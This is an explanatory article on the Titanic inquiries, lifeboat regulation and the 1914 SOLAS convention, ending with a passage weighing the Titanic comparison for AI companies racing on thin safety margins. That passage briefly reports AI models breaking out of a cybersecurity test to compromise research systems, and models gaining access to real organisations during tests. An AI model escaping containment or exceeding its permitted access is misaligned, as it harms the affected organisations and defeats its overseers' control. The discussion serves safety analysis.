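# The Titanic, the 1914 Safety of Life at Sea Convention, and the lessons drawn for AI safety

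## The sinking, the "unsinkable" claim and the two inquiries

The *Titanic* was a British passenger liner that struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912, during its first voyage, and sank within three hours. About 1,500 people died. Britain and the United States each held an official inquiry, and in January 1914 a conference in London produced the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare AI companies to shipping lines that raced with thin safety margins, meaning little protection beyond what they expected to need. Others cite the convention as evidence that binding rules arrive only after a catastrophe. Both arguments depend on claims about the ship, its lifeboats and its captain, and the inquiry records support some of these claims much better than others.

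The British inquiry produced the more detailed account. Lord Mersey, sitting as wreck commissioner with five assessors, heard 97 witnesses and signed his findings on 30 July 1912. The US Senate reprinted his report, usually called the Mersey report, as the British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912). The Board of Trade, the British government department that made and enforced safety rules for merchant ships, had requested the inquiry and written its 26 questions. In the last question, the Board invited the court to report on the Board's own rules.

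### The night of 14 April

The *Titanic* belonged to the White Star Line, a British company controlled by an American shipping group, International Mercantile Marine. The ship's gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume, was 46,328. Fifteen bulkheads divided the hull into 16 watertight compartments. The builders, Harland & Wolff, spaced the bulkheads so that the ship would float with any two compartments flooded.

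Wireless warnings of ice arrived all through Sunday 14 April. Captain Edward Smith acknowledged one from the *Caronia* in the morning and another from the *Baltic* in the early afternoon. He handed the second to J. Bruce Ismay, White Star's chairman, who was aboard as a passenger and kept it until 7.15 pm. A third message, which the *Titanic*'s operators overheard from the *Californian*, went to the bridge. Two others apparently never reached the bridge. One of these, from the *Mesaba* at 9.40 pm, reported heavy pack ice and many large icebergs close to the ship. The operator on duty was busy sending passengers' messages and, Mersey thought, had probably put the warning aside.

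Mersey found that the captain and at least three of his officers knew that evening that they were entering a region where they might meet ice, so the lost messages matter less than they seem to. They told the lookouts to watch for ice and kept on at about 22 knots. There was no moon, and the sea was so flat that no ripples broke at the foot of an iceberg to make it easier to see. Mersey estimated that the lookouts saw the iceberg from about 500 yards away. In later trials at that speed, the *Titanic*'s sister ship, the *Olympic*, took about 37 seconds and 466 yards to make the small turn that the *Titanic* had made when it struck at 11.40 pm.

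The ice damaged about 300 feet of the hull in less than ten seconds. The ship would still have floated with its four forward compartments flooded, but a fifth, the foremost boiler room, flooded too. This pulled the bow down far enough for water to rise over the top of the next bulkhead, fill the compartment behind it and then spill over the following bulkhead. The pumps could not remove the water fast enough. The *Titanic* sank at 2.20 am, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the collision.

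### Lifeboat places, people aboard and people saved

The ship carried 20 boats, more than the law required under the Board of Trade's 1894 boat scale, its table of minimum lifeboats by tonnage. The Mersey report gives these figures:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |
| People aboard | 2,201 |
| Lifeboat places | 1,178 |
| People picked up by the rescue ship *Carpathia* | 712 |
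| People finally saved (one died after rescue) | 711 |

Other counts differ slightly. The *Abandoning Ship* chapter of the American inquiry's report lists 1,176 lifeboat places and 706 survivors, and the Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Titanic Disaster* gives the inquiry's count of people aboard as 2,240.

The lifeboats had places for 54 per cent of the people aboard, and for 33 per cent of those the ship could lawfully have carried. If the crew had filled every seat, 1,023 people would still have had none, but 466 seats stayed empty. Roughly a third of the 1,490 deaths therefore correspond to unused seats, and the rest to a shortage of seats. More boats would not necessarily have saved everyone else, because the crew ran out of time to launch the boats they had. They launched eighteen, and the last two, collapsible boats stowed on the roof of the officers' quarters, floated off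 as the ship went under. The sea was dead calm, and the Senate committee doubted whether any of the boats would have reached the water undamaged in a rough sea.

Boats left half empty partly because the crew had held no proper boat drill, and some of the men had not looked at the printed lists that assigned them to boats. The evacuation also started slowly. The officers realised at about midnight that the ship could not survive, gave the order to uncover the boats at 12.05 and began loading at about 12.30. The first boat left at about 12.45, more than an hour after the collision, with 27 people in a boat built for 65. Another, built for 40, left with 12.

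Passengers were also reluctant to board the lifeboats. The drop to the water was 65 feet, the ship seemed steady, and many thought it safer to stay. Some women would not leave their husbands. News that the *Carpathia* was coming, and the lights of another ship on the horizon, may have encouraged people to wait. Some officers wrongly feared that a full boat would buckle as it was lowered. The captain seems to have planned to fill the remaining places from doors lower in the hull, but nobody opened the doors.

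The Senate committee criticized the loading of the lifeboats more bluntly than Mersey did. It found no system, no direction on how many people each boat should take and no agreement on how many crew each one needed. Officers admitted only women and children on one side of the ship, while almost as many men as women got in on the other. The committee concluded that several hundred people had died needlessly because the boats were not filled.

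The *Carpathia* was 58 miles away when it answered, but the *Californian* was closer. It had stopped for the night in loose ice, no more than 8 to 10 miles from the *Titanic* by Mersey's estimate. Its officers saw eight white rockets and tried to signal by lamp, but its only wireless operator had gone to bed. Mersey believed that the *Californian* could have reached the *Titanic* and might have saved many, if not all, of those who died.

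### Who called the ship unsinkable, and when

Richard Howells, a cultural sociologist at King's College London, argued in *The Unsinkable Myth* (2012) that nobody really called the *Titanic* unsinkable until it had sunk. In his account, the public added the word afterwards because it turned a random accident into a moral tale of pride and punishment, like a Greek myth. His main evidence is the *Olympic*, which had the same safety features and entered service first. He wrote that because the *Olympic* did not sink, nobody ever called it unsinkable. Snopes quotes and rejects a similar claim made in 1981 by Philip Howard, a journalist at the London *Times*.

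Printed sources contradict Howells on this point. *How the Titanic Became 'Unsinkable'*, by the *Titanic* researcher George Behe, collects many of them. In a September 1910 brochure, White Star described the two sister ships as "designed to be unsinkable", as far as that was possible. In October 1910 the *New York Times* reported the claim that the *Olympic* would be "practically unsinkable and absolutely unburnable", which refutes the argument from the *Olympic*. In 1911 *The Shipbuilder*, a trade journal, explained that the captain could close the watertight doors with an electric switch and so "make the vessel practically unsinkable". The journal is a less independent source than its title suggests, because Bill Sauder, an expert on the ships' construction whom Behe consulted, found that its staff had copied long stretches of the issue from White Star's sales material.

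White Star later defended the wording by insisting that it had said only what the ship was *designed* to be, according to History on the Net. That is true of the brochure, but Philip Franklin, vice president of the parent company, went further. He told reporters in New York on 15 April 1912 that the ship was "absolutely unsinkable" and that it made no difference what it hit. The *Titanic* had already sunk, but Franklin did not know it, so his remarks show what the company believed before it knew of any disaster to explain. Once the news reached him, he said that he had relied on "the best expert advice". Ismay gave the British inquiry much the same account. *107 #3* (2019), a post on the *Titanic* author Tim Maltin's website, quotes his testimony that the ship "was looked upon as practically unsinkable" and as "a lifeboat in herself".

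Behe's evidence for a wider popular belief is more uneven. Much of it is conversations that survivors and friends of the dead recalled after the sinking, when the irony was obvious, and the boasts attributed to Captain Smith reached the newspapers only on 17 and 18 April. Behe sees no reason to doubt these accounts, but Howells's theory also predicts such memories, so they cannot settle the dispute. Two private documents written before the sinking are better evidence. A Canadian passenger, Thomson Beattie, sent his mother a postcard before the voyage saying that he was coming home "in a new, unsinkable boat". On 11 April Albert Ervine, one of the Harland & Wolff men sent to monitor the ship, wrote to his mother that a collision could not sink it.

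The absolute version of the claim grew after the sinking, including the story of a deckhand who tells a nervous passenger that God himself could not sink the ship. As National Geographic puts it, "Over time, the adverb evaporated." The more modest claim was real, and it was an engineering judgment about a particular kind of accident. The designers had in mind a blow that would breach two compartments, such as another ship striking the hull right at a bulkhead. The *Titanic* had margin to spare against that, but none against a glancing blow along 300 feet of hull.

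The belief that the ship was unsinkable also did harm on the night of the sinking. Lawrence Beesley, a survivor whom Behe quotes, thought faith in the ship's construction made so many people decline a seat in the lifeboats.

### Full speed near ice

Mersey formally found that the ship was lost through "excessive speed", but he declined to blame the captain. He gave his reasons in the part of the report headed *Action That Should Have Been Taken*, which is the passage that matters most for any comparison with other industries.

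Mersey wrote that Smith had two safe options, to steer well to the south or to slow down as night came on. Smith did neither, because for a quarter of a century or more liners on that route had dealt with ice on clear nights by holding their course, keeping up their speed and trusting the lookout. Experience had seemed to justify the practice, and Mersey accepted witnesses' evidence that no casualties had resulted from it. He thought it "probably" came from competition and the public's desire for quick passages rather than from the judgment of navigators.

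Mersey rejected counsel's suggestion that Ismay's presence, and his conversation with the chief engineer about speed and coal, had pushed Smith to hurry. The evidence showed no attempt at a record or even an exceptionally quick crossing, and the ship never ran at full speed. The court's findings therefore contradict the popular picture of a captain racing for a trophy. Competition had acted more slowly, by shaping what every captain on the route regarded as normal.

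White Star's written policy put safety ahead of speed. Each captain, on first appointment to a command, received a letter telling him to "dismiss all idea of competitive passages" and to lose time rather than run the slightest avoidable risk. Harold Sanderson, a director, testified that the company told captains not to treat the letter as a formality. The company had no special instructions about ice. A more cautious route would not have taken much longer. Mersey noted that moving the turning point some 240 miles to the south-east would have added about 220 miles, or ten hours' steaming for a 22-knot ship. The big Atlantic companies provisionally adopted that route after the disaster.

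The captain's legal defence was that he had done what other skilled men would have done. Mersey, the court's president, had leaned towards this view during the hearings. According to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he said one could imagine that every man in the trade had been negligent for twenty years, but he would sooner call following so old a practice an error of judgment. In the inquiry's report, he called Smith's decision "a very grievous mistake" but found no negligence in it. He added that the same conduct "would without doubt be negligence in any similar case in the future".

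The ruling is fair to Smith, but it reflects badly on the industry's reasoning. Twenty-five years without an accident is weak evidence that a practice is safe when the accident is rare and very large. A practice with a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year has more than a one-in-four chance of going 25 years without one. The ships had also grown over those years, so the same practice put more lives at risk on each voyage.

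### The Senate inquiry

The American investigation was faster. A Senate subcommittee under William Alden Smith of Michigan opened hearings in New York on 19 April, four days after the sinking, and examined 82 witnesses. Under the resolution that created it, printed at the head of the U.S. Senate's *Report*, the subcommittee was to investigate, among other things, whether Congress could take steps towards an international agreement on safety at sea. The committee reported on 28 May 1912, two months before Mersey.

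The US Senate inquiry's findings centred on how unprepared the ship and crew were. According to the Levin Center's summary, the ship had undergone only six or seven hours of trials, the officers did not discuss the ice warnings, and nobody reduced speed or added lookouts.

The judgment that the captain showed "indifference to danger" comes from the speech Senator Smith gave when he presented the report, though writers sometimes attribute it to the committee. In the speech, which survives in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Smith called the captain's indifference "one of the direct and contributing causes" of the tragedy. The speech and the report are easy to confuse because the Senate printed them in a single document, *"Titanic" Disaster*, and one newspaper ran its story under the headings "Senator Smith's Report" and "An Amazing Speech". A Washington dispatch of 28 May, which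 the Museum of the City of San Francisco has preserved, kept the two apart and noted that the senator "personally took much stronger ground". The contrast with Mersey on the captain's conduct is therefore largely a contrast with Smith, not with the committee.

In its *Recommendations*, the committee called for a lifeboat place for every passenger and crew member, at least four skilled crew members for each boat, and boat drills twice a month. Passengers should be assigned to boats before sailing, with the shortest route to the boat posted in each stateroom. A wireless operator should be on duty day and night. New ships should stay afloat with any two adjacent compartments flooded, a standard the *Titanic* had met, and should also have a second watertight skin inside the hull.

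The committee also proposed a means of enforcement. The United States accepted the inspection certificates of countries whose laws resembled its own, so a British ship with too few lifeboats could take on passengers in New York. The committee wrote that unless those countries revised their laws soon, Congress should end the arrangement and license no ship to carry passengers from American ports until it fully met American rules. Because the Atlantic lines depended on that traffic, the threat affected far more than American ships. Ismay had already told the senators that his company's ships would no longer leave port with more people than their lifeboats could hold.

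### Mersey's recommendations

Mersey made 24 *Recommendations*. The central one was that the number of lifeboats should depend on how many people a ship was to carry rather than on its tonnage. The boats should have room for everyone aboard, though the Board of Trade could relax this where it judged full provision impracticable. He also recommended ending a rule that let shipowners carry fewer boats if their ships had good watertight compartments. He thought compartments supremely important, but he wanted both protections, each independent of the other. He expected some readers to find boats for everyone extravagant, and noted that neither Britain nor, so far as he knew, any other country had ever enforced such a requirement.

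Several other proposals addressed particular failures that night. Crews should hold boat drills soon after leaving port and at least weekly after that. Ships should carry enough trained operators to keep the wireless manned around the clock. A ship with reports of ice near its track should go at moderate speed in the dark or change course to pass well clear, and companies should include this in their regulations. The Board of Trade should gain the power to examine the designs of passenger ships early in construction and order changes. At the time, it could insist on only four watertight bulkheads, which Mersey called "quite inadequate".

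The last recommendation was to hold an international conference to agree, as far as possible, on the subdivision of ships, lifesaving equipment, wireless, searchlights and speed near ice. The British government convened one in London the following year.

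## The lifeboat rule and the 1914 convention

The boat scale that Mersey wanted to replace dated from 1894, and its top class covered ships with a gross tonnage of "10,000 and upwards". The largest emigrant steamer then afloat, the *Lucania*, measured 12,952 tons, so the scale suited the ships of its day well enough. The *Titanic*, at 46,328 tons, was more than three and a half times as large but fell into the same class.

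### The 1894 boat scale

Mersey worked through the arithmetic in the chapter of his report headed *Board of Trade's Administration*. Every ship in the top class needed at least 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower boats over the side, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. A further rule covered emigrant ships, which included the *Titanic*. If the boats under davits could not hold everyone aboard, a large emigrant ship had to carry extra boats or rafts, but only enough to bring the total to three-quarters more than the table's minimum:

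5,500 + (¾ × 5,500) = 5,500 + 4,125 = 9,625 cubic feet

The lifeboat rule required the Titanic to provide room for 962 people, at 10 cubic feet each, or 27 per cent of the 3,547 it could lawfully carry. A ship of 12,000 tons had to provide the same amount.

Under Rule 12, owners had to provide only half of the extra boats and rafts if a ship's watertight compartments satisfied the Board. This would have cut the *Titanic*'s requirement to 756 places. White Star never asked for the reduction and did not need it, since the ship had 1,178 places. Mersey found that owners used Rule 12 so rarely that it had no practical importance, though the idea behind it came up again in 1911.

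Official committees had already asked for much more than this. Under the Passengers Act of 1855, no ship had to carry boats for more than 216 people. Three of the Board's officers pointed out in 1886 that a liner could therefore leave port with 1,200 people aboard and boats for fewer than a fifth of them. They recommended doubling the boats that the law required and persuading owners to add enough collapsible boats and rafts for everyone else. In 1887 a select committee of the House of Commons, under the naval officer Lord Charles Beresford, wanted to compel owners instead. It accepted that many ships could not carry enough wooden boats for everyone, or enough crew to man them, but it still wanted the law to require whatever mixture of boats and other gear would "best provide for the safety of all on board in moderate weather". Parliament passed an Act in 1888, and the Board made rules under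 it, but the 1894 scale left large emigrant ships well short of that aim.

### Why the Board left the scale alone

Sir Alfred Chalmers, a former ship's master, was the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 until August 1911. He told the inquiry why he had advised against any change (*Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*). He said that the Atlantic trade was the safest mode of travel in the world, and that a government department should not regulate it while its record was clean. Ships had become stronger and better subdivided as they grew, he said, and the companies had agreed on fixed routes, which reduced the risk of collision and helped ships avoid ice and fog. Wireless had also spread through the Atlantic fleets since 1901. He thought that the scale already provided as many boats as a crew could launch quickly and the decks could hold, and that more boats would need more seamen, who would have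 no other work during the crossing. Owners were already carrying more boats than the law required, and he believed that the state should not intervene while they did.

Some of this was sound, since the *Titanic*'s crew ran out of time to launch all the boats they had. But several of the protections that Chalmers relied on were voluntary, so he had in effect accepted fewer lifeboats in return for precautions that the Board could not enforce. Companies chose the routes, and no British rule made passenger ships carry wireless. The Conservative MP Martin Archer-Shee attacked the lack of a wireless rule in a Commons debate in May 1912 (Hansard, 1912).

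Mersey and Chalmers also disagreed about why owners fitted more boats than the scale required. Chalmers thought that they did it to attract passengers and that the extra boats were "unnecessary to safety". Mersey took the extra boats as evidence that the owners themselves thought the scale too low. He told Chalmers that his opinion contradicted what British and German companies did.

Even Chalmers's opposition did not depend on the practical objections. When he returned to the stand, in *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers, cont*, a lawyer asked whether boats for everyone would be desirable if a ship like the *Titanic* could practicably carry them. He said no, because the trade's record showed that they were unnecessary. Another lawyer, Clement Edwards, reminded him that the Board had drawn up the 1894 scale because ships had outgrown an older table that stopped at 1,500 tons, and asked why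 growth to 40,000 tons had not justified another extension. Chalmers replied that other safety improvements had more than kept pace. He did not think the disaster called for a change to any regulation, because the Board "guards against ordinary occurrences, not extraordinary". This principle is poorly suited to lifeboats, because passengers need them only when something extraordinary has happened.

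In his report, Mersey wrote that there was "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but that it did not justify the delay. He reasoned that a provision made in 1894 could not still be enough when builders were launching ships of 45,000 tons. He noted that some owners had recognised this by exceeding the scale, and that the Board had begun to revise it before Chalmers retired.

### The 1911 revision

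The *Olympic* prompted the revision. Chalmers testified that the largest liners before it measured about 31,000 tons, and that he thought the jump to 45,000 was big enough to refer the scale to the Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee. In November 1910 a Member of Parliament pointed out that the *Olympic* would have only 14 lifeboats. The government answered that the ship would also carry two ordinary boats, and that the total exceeded the legal minimum. After another question in Parliament, in February 1911, the President of the Board of Trade promised to consult the committee.

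The Board first asked its principal officers in Liverpool, London and Glasgow to draft longer scales, and all three proposed large increases. Its principal ship surveyor, W. D. Archer, went further than any of them. His scale required 24,937 cubic feet of boats for a ship of the *Titanic*'s tonnage, more than enough for everyone aboard on the night of the sinking. But he also proposed a large reduction for ships with efficient watertight compartments, to encourage builders to make ships that would serve as their own lifeboats.

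On 4 April 1911 the Board wrote to the advisory committee to ask how to extend the table to ships of 50,000 tons and above, but suggested that boat capacity need not rise in proportion to tonnage. It also asked whether well-subdivided ships should be exempt from carrying any additional boats and rafts. The idea of a complete exemption therefore came to the committee from the regulator. Shipowners did sit on the committee, which Chalmers thought made its advice easier for the industry to accept.

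The committee replied on 4 July with the *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. It doubted that ships could carry more davits, so it kept 16 boats under davits for every size and added up to eight more that crews could launch from the same davits. For ships of 45,000 tons and over, this came to 8,300 cubic feet, and the three-quarters rule raised it to 14,525. Ships with efficient compartments and wireless, however, would need only the 8,300. These are the results for a ship of the *Titanic*'s size, at 10 cubic feet per person:

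| | Places required | Places required with efficient watertight compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 scale | 962 | 756 |
| Archer's scale, February 1911 | 2,493 | 1,750 |
| Advisory committee, July 1911 | 1,452 | 830 (if also fitted with wireless) |

The *Titanic* had wireless, and Mersey thought its compartments would probably have qualified. If so, the committee's new rule would have required 348 fewer lifeboat places than the ship carried. Chalmers had told the inquiry that a committee would always require less than owners provided voluntarily, and on these figures he was right.

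The Board then took nine months to answer, because it first wanted to settle the proper proportions of a lifeboat and the experiments took time. Its reply is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, though Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier. The letter brought no new rule into force. The Board had no objection to more davits on new ships and asked the committee for a thorough revision. It thought that the exemption for watertight compartments needed a separate expert committee, and it had still not decided whether new rules should apply to existing ships.

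Archer-Shee told the Commons that the Board's inaction on the 1911 report was neglect, and moved to cut the President's salary by £100. He did not mention the exemption when he said the committee had recommended nearly 50 per cent more boat and raft space. The Board did delay, but this probably made no difference to the *Titanic*. Of the proposals in the table, only Archer's would have put more boats on the ship despite its compartments.

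Beresford, whose own committee had asked for life-saving gear for all a quarter of a century earlier, told members in the same debate, "do not overdo the boats". He thought a rolling ship would smash them against its side, and that it was better to build ships that stayed afloat longer. He also wanted the rules to be international. He said that when Britain alone limited how heavily ships could be loaded, Norwegian owners bought British steamers and carried 300 to 400 tons more than the British limit allowed. Stricter lifeboat rules for British ships alone might shift trade to foreign owners in the same way.

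### The terms of the 1914 convention

Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first SOLAS convention on 20 January 1914. The Spectator (1914) credited the idea of the conference to the German Emperor and marvelled that so many governments had agreed on so technical a subject in two months. Mersey presided, and the British delegation also included Archer and Sir Norman Hill, chairman of the advisory committee that had proposed a low scale of lifeboat provision in 1911.

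The Swedish treaty series, *Sveriges överenskommelser med främmande makter*, printed the convention's French text beside a Swedish translation under the title *Internationell konvention rörande betryggande av säkerheten för människoliv till sjöss* (1914). Most of the rules covered powered merchant ships carrying more than 12 passengers between countries. Several dealt directly with what had gone wrong in the 1912 Titanic disaster.

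The convention called for two ships to search for drifting ice throughout the ice season, and to study ice and destroy abandoned wrecks for the rest of the year. It invited the United States to run the service and divided the cost, with Britain paying 30 per cent and Germany, France and the United States 15 per cent each. A captain who received a report of ice on or near his course had to slow down at night or turn well away from it, which reversed the practice Captain Smith had followed. Companies could still choose their Atlantic routes but had to publish them. The record page *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, from the UK's National Archives, describes owners as compelled to follow the main companies' routes, but in Article 13 governments promised only to use their influence.

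The 1914 convention required ships with 50 or more people aboard to carry wireless, with few exceptions, and on transatlantic voyages someone had to listen day and night. A captain who received a distress call had to go to the ship's aid. If he could not or did not need to, he had to tell the ship's captain at once and record his reasons in the log.

The convention's rules for dividing hulls into watertight compartments applied only to ships begun after 1 July 1915. They were based on floodable length, which the American trade journal *Marine Review* explained in *Safety at Sea* (1914). For any point along the ship, this is the longest stretch of hull, centred on that point, that can flood without the ship sinking past a line three inches below the deck to which the bulkheads rise. Designers had to assume that water would fill 80 per cent of a steamship's engine and boiler space, 60 per cent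 of its cargo holds and 95 per cent of its passenger spaces. The permitted length of each compartment depended on the floodable length, and the standard was strictest for the longest ships that mainly carried passengers.

Article 40 of the 1914 convention forbade a ship to carry more people than its lifeboats and rafts together could hold. The detailed regulations required enough boats for 75 per cent of those aboard, or a minimum boat capacity set by the ship's length, whichever was greater. For a ship as long as the *Titanic*, the minimum was 36,450 cubic feet, or about 3,645 people at 10 cubic feet each. That exceeds the *Titanic*'s full legal load, so a new ship of its size would in practice have needed boats for everyone. The raft allowance mattered more for shorter ships with many passengers. *The Spectator* omitted the length-based minimum when it reported in 1914 that ships needed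 boats for three-quarters of the people aboard and boats or rafts for the rest, and the National Archives omits the raft allowance when it describes the requirement as lifeboats for everyone.

Rafts were a compromise with critics such as Beresford. *The Spectator* supported room for everyone but compared lowering a boat from a liner's upper deck to lowering it from the top windows of a tall house. It also cited the *Volturno*, a ship lost to fire in 1913, and said the passengers who died were those who took to the boats.

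The convention required every crew member to have an emergency post, shown on a list displayed around the ship, and its regulations laid down musters and drills. Each lifeboat needed a minimum number of crew certified as competent to handle boats. A ship that met the rules received a safety certificate, valid for up to a year, from its own government. Other member states had to accept it, and their port officials could check only that it was valid and that the ship broadly matched it. *The Spectator* expected companies to find that sailing without a certificate did not pay.

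The president of the American seamen's union, Andrew Furuseth, withdrew from the conference before it finished. *The Spectator* guessed that he objected to letting crew who were not deckhands qualify to handle lifeboats, and accused the union of putting exclusiveness before human life. The accusation was unfair, because after the muddled loading of the *Titanic*'s boats, a seamen's leader had good reason to care who would be in charge of lifeboats.

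### Ratification and postponement

War broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914, and only five of the 13 countries ratified the convention, though *The Spectator* had assumed in January that ratification was certain. The five were Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The treaty record *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, published by the UK Parliament, also lists separate ratifications by Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Germany, France and the United States signed but never ratified, so on the *Titanic*'s route from Southampton to New York, the convention bound Britain but not the United States.

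The same record gives 1 July 1915 as the date the convention came into force. The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) said it had "never really been put into force" and that no ratifying state had enforced all of it. Both can be true, because the convention bound the states that had ratified it under Article 71, whatever the others did, but a treaty has no effect on shipowners until governments apply it. Britain put off applying this one for as long as the convention lasted.

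Parliament passed the Merchant Shipping (Convention) Act on 10 August 1914, six days after Britain entered the war. The Act was to take effect on 1 July 1915, but the government could postpone it repeatedly, by up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of postponements. When Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, deposited Britain's ratification on 30 December 1914, he attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. On 2 June 1915 the government postponed the Act to January 1916, as the President of the Board of Trade confirmed in Hansard (1915). Further orders followed, including one dated 20 November 1928 and printed in The London Gazette (1928), which moved the start from January 1929 to January 1930.

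The war explains the first few postponements but not those of the 1920s, when Britain had been at peace for years. With the United States, Germany and France outside the convention, enforcing it would have bound British ships more tightly than some of their main competitors, the danger Beresford had described in 1912. This is a plausible explanation for the later postponements, but it is unproven because the only reason given in the orders is expediency.

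By 1929 the rules were out of date as well as unenforced. A second conference met in London that spring, and *The Spectator* reported that experts still disagreed about "boats for all". Some wanted a place in a boat for everyone, while others wanted only as many boats as a crew could be certain of launching. Governments signed a new convention on 31 May 1929. In March 1932 Britain passed the Act to carry it out, and the convention took effect in 1933, almost 21 years after the *Titanic* sank.

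### What changed sooner

Ships did change during those 21 years. In 1912 White Star promised boats for all, and the Atlantic companies moved to a more southerly route. In July of that year Congress required ships with 50 or more people aboard to keep a wireless operator on duty at all times. The United States already had two ships on ice patrol when the delegates signed the 1914 convention. By 1929, according to *The Spectator*, British wireless law was ahead of every other country's, covering all ships of 1,600 tons or more and all those carrying at least 12 passengers, and requiring a continuous watch on those with at least 50. Each of these steps needed the consent of only one company or one government, or of a few firms that already worked together.

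Adding lifeboats may have helped capsize at least one ship. On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. Its owners had put more boats and rafts on its upper decks weeks earlier. The historian George Hilton argued that the added weight was decisive, but the *Eastland* had been unstable for years, and a federal appeals court later blamed the engineer's handling of the ballast tanks.

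## The comparison with AI companies racing on thin safety margins

The best-known comparison between the *Titanic* and an AI company comes from William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years. He was on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Scoop* that Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, having lost faith in the company's commitments to safety.

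### Saunders's comparison

Saunders said on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast that he had resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". The Inquirer news site's *Former OpenAI employee* gives the date as 3 July 2024. While at OpenAI, he had sometimes asked himself whether its path was more like that of the *Titanic* or the Apollo programme. As quoted in Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left*, he found it unsettling that OpenAI was trying to change the world while its priorities at each release were "more like a product company".

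Saunders contrasted the *Titanic*, which people called unsinkable and which lacked lifeboats for everyone, with Apollo, his example of redundancy. Victor Tangermann quotes Saunders's example of Apollo 13 in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970, and the three astronauts survived by sheltering in their lunar lander. Apollo 13 was itself a serious accident, so Saunders was praising spare capacity and the ability to adapt.

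He wanted OpenAI to invest in more "lifeboats". According to Windows Central, these included delaying new language models so that researchers had time to study their possible harms, and the disasters he feared included large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such a delay is a precaution taken before anything goes wrong, so it is more like slowing down near ice than like a lifeboat.

Saunders took his concerns to a Senate subcommittee that September, saying in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He was still using the *Titanic* comparison in February 2025 and expected a significant AI incident within three years, according to *Former OpenAI Engineer Warns of Impending AI Catastrophe*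 (2025), an OECD entry in an international database of AI incidents. The entry's summary is AI-generated and may not reflect his exact words.

The comparison combines four claims about how an organisation comes to take too much risk: competition determines how fast it moves, people take a clean record as proof of safety, they treat a safeguard against accidents as a reason not to prepare for one, and warnings do not change what it does.

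### Competition and speed

The comparison can rest only on Mersey's finding that competition had probably helped make it normal for ships to keep full speed near ice. It fails if it depends on a captain racing for a prize, because the *Titanic* was not attempting a record.

The evidence about AI companies is more direct, because their own staff describe a race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement carries particular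 weight because it applies to his own employer.

OpenAI's safety rules also take competitors into account. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a change highlighted in the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company said that it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". White Star's letter to its captains was stricter on paper, but Captain Smith still followed the usual practice near ice, so a written policy is weak evidence of either company's conduct.

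Governments and investors add to the pressure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a company or country that cares only about itself. People can race hard and still be wrong about what they would gain. The Atlantic lines are a good example, since the safer southern route would have added about ten hours to each crossing, and White Star lost its newest ship.

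The shipping lines agreed to that route only after a disaster, but because they adopted it together, none of them lost time to the others. Many people in AI want similar coordination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted about 1,337 signatories to a statement by AI company employees asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, also called for joint action by the companies, backed by governments.

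### Clean records and clean tests

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's former adviser, had opposed more lifeboats largely because of the Atlantic trade's good safety record. AI companies cannot cite such a record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models gained access to real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

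Clean test results can mislead much as a clean record can. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. When staff began using it on a limited scale, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

AI companies have seen safeguards fail before a disaster on the scale of the *Titanic*, an advantage the Atlantic lines lacked. Security experts interviewed in Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. But if one escape after another does little harm, staff may come to regard escapes as routine, much as captains came to regard ice.

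### Safeguards and preparation for their failure

The inquiry record supports this claim more than the other three, although it is evidence against officials more than against White Star. Officials had deliberately kept the legal minimum for lifeboats low, and in 1911 the Board's advisory committee proposed accepting good watertight compartments in place of some of the boats. This contradicts Windows Central's summary of Saunders, which says that the people behind the *Titanic* forgot to install enough lifeboats.

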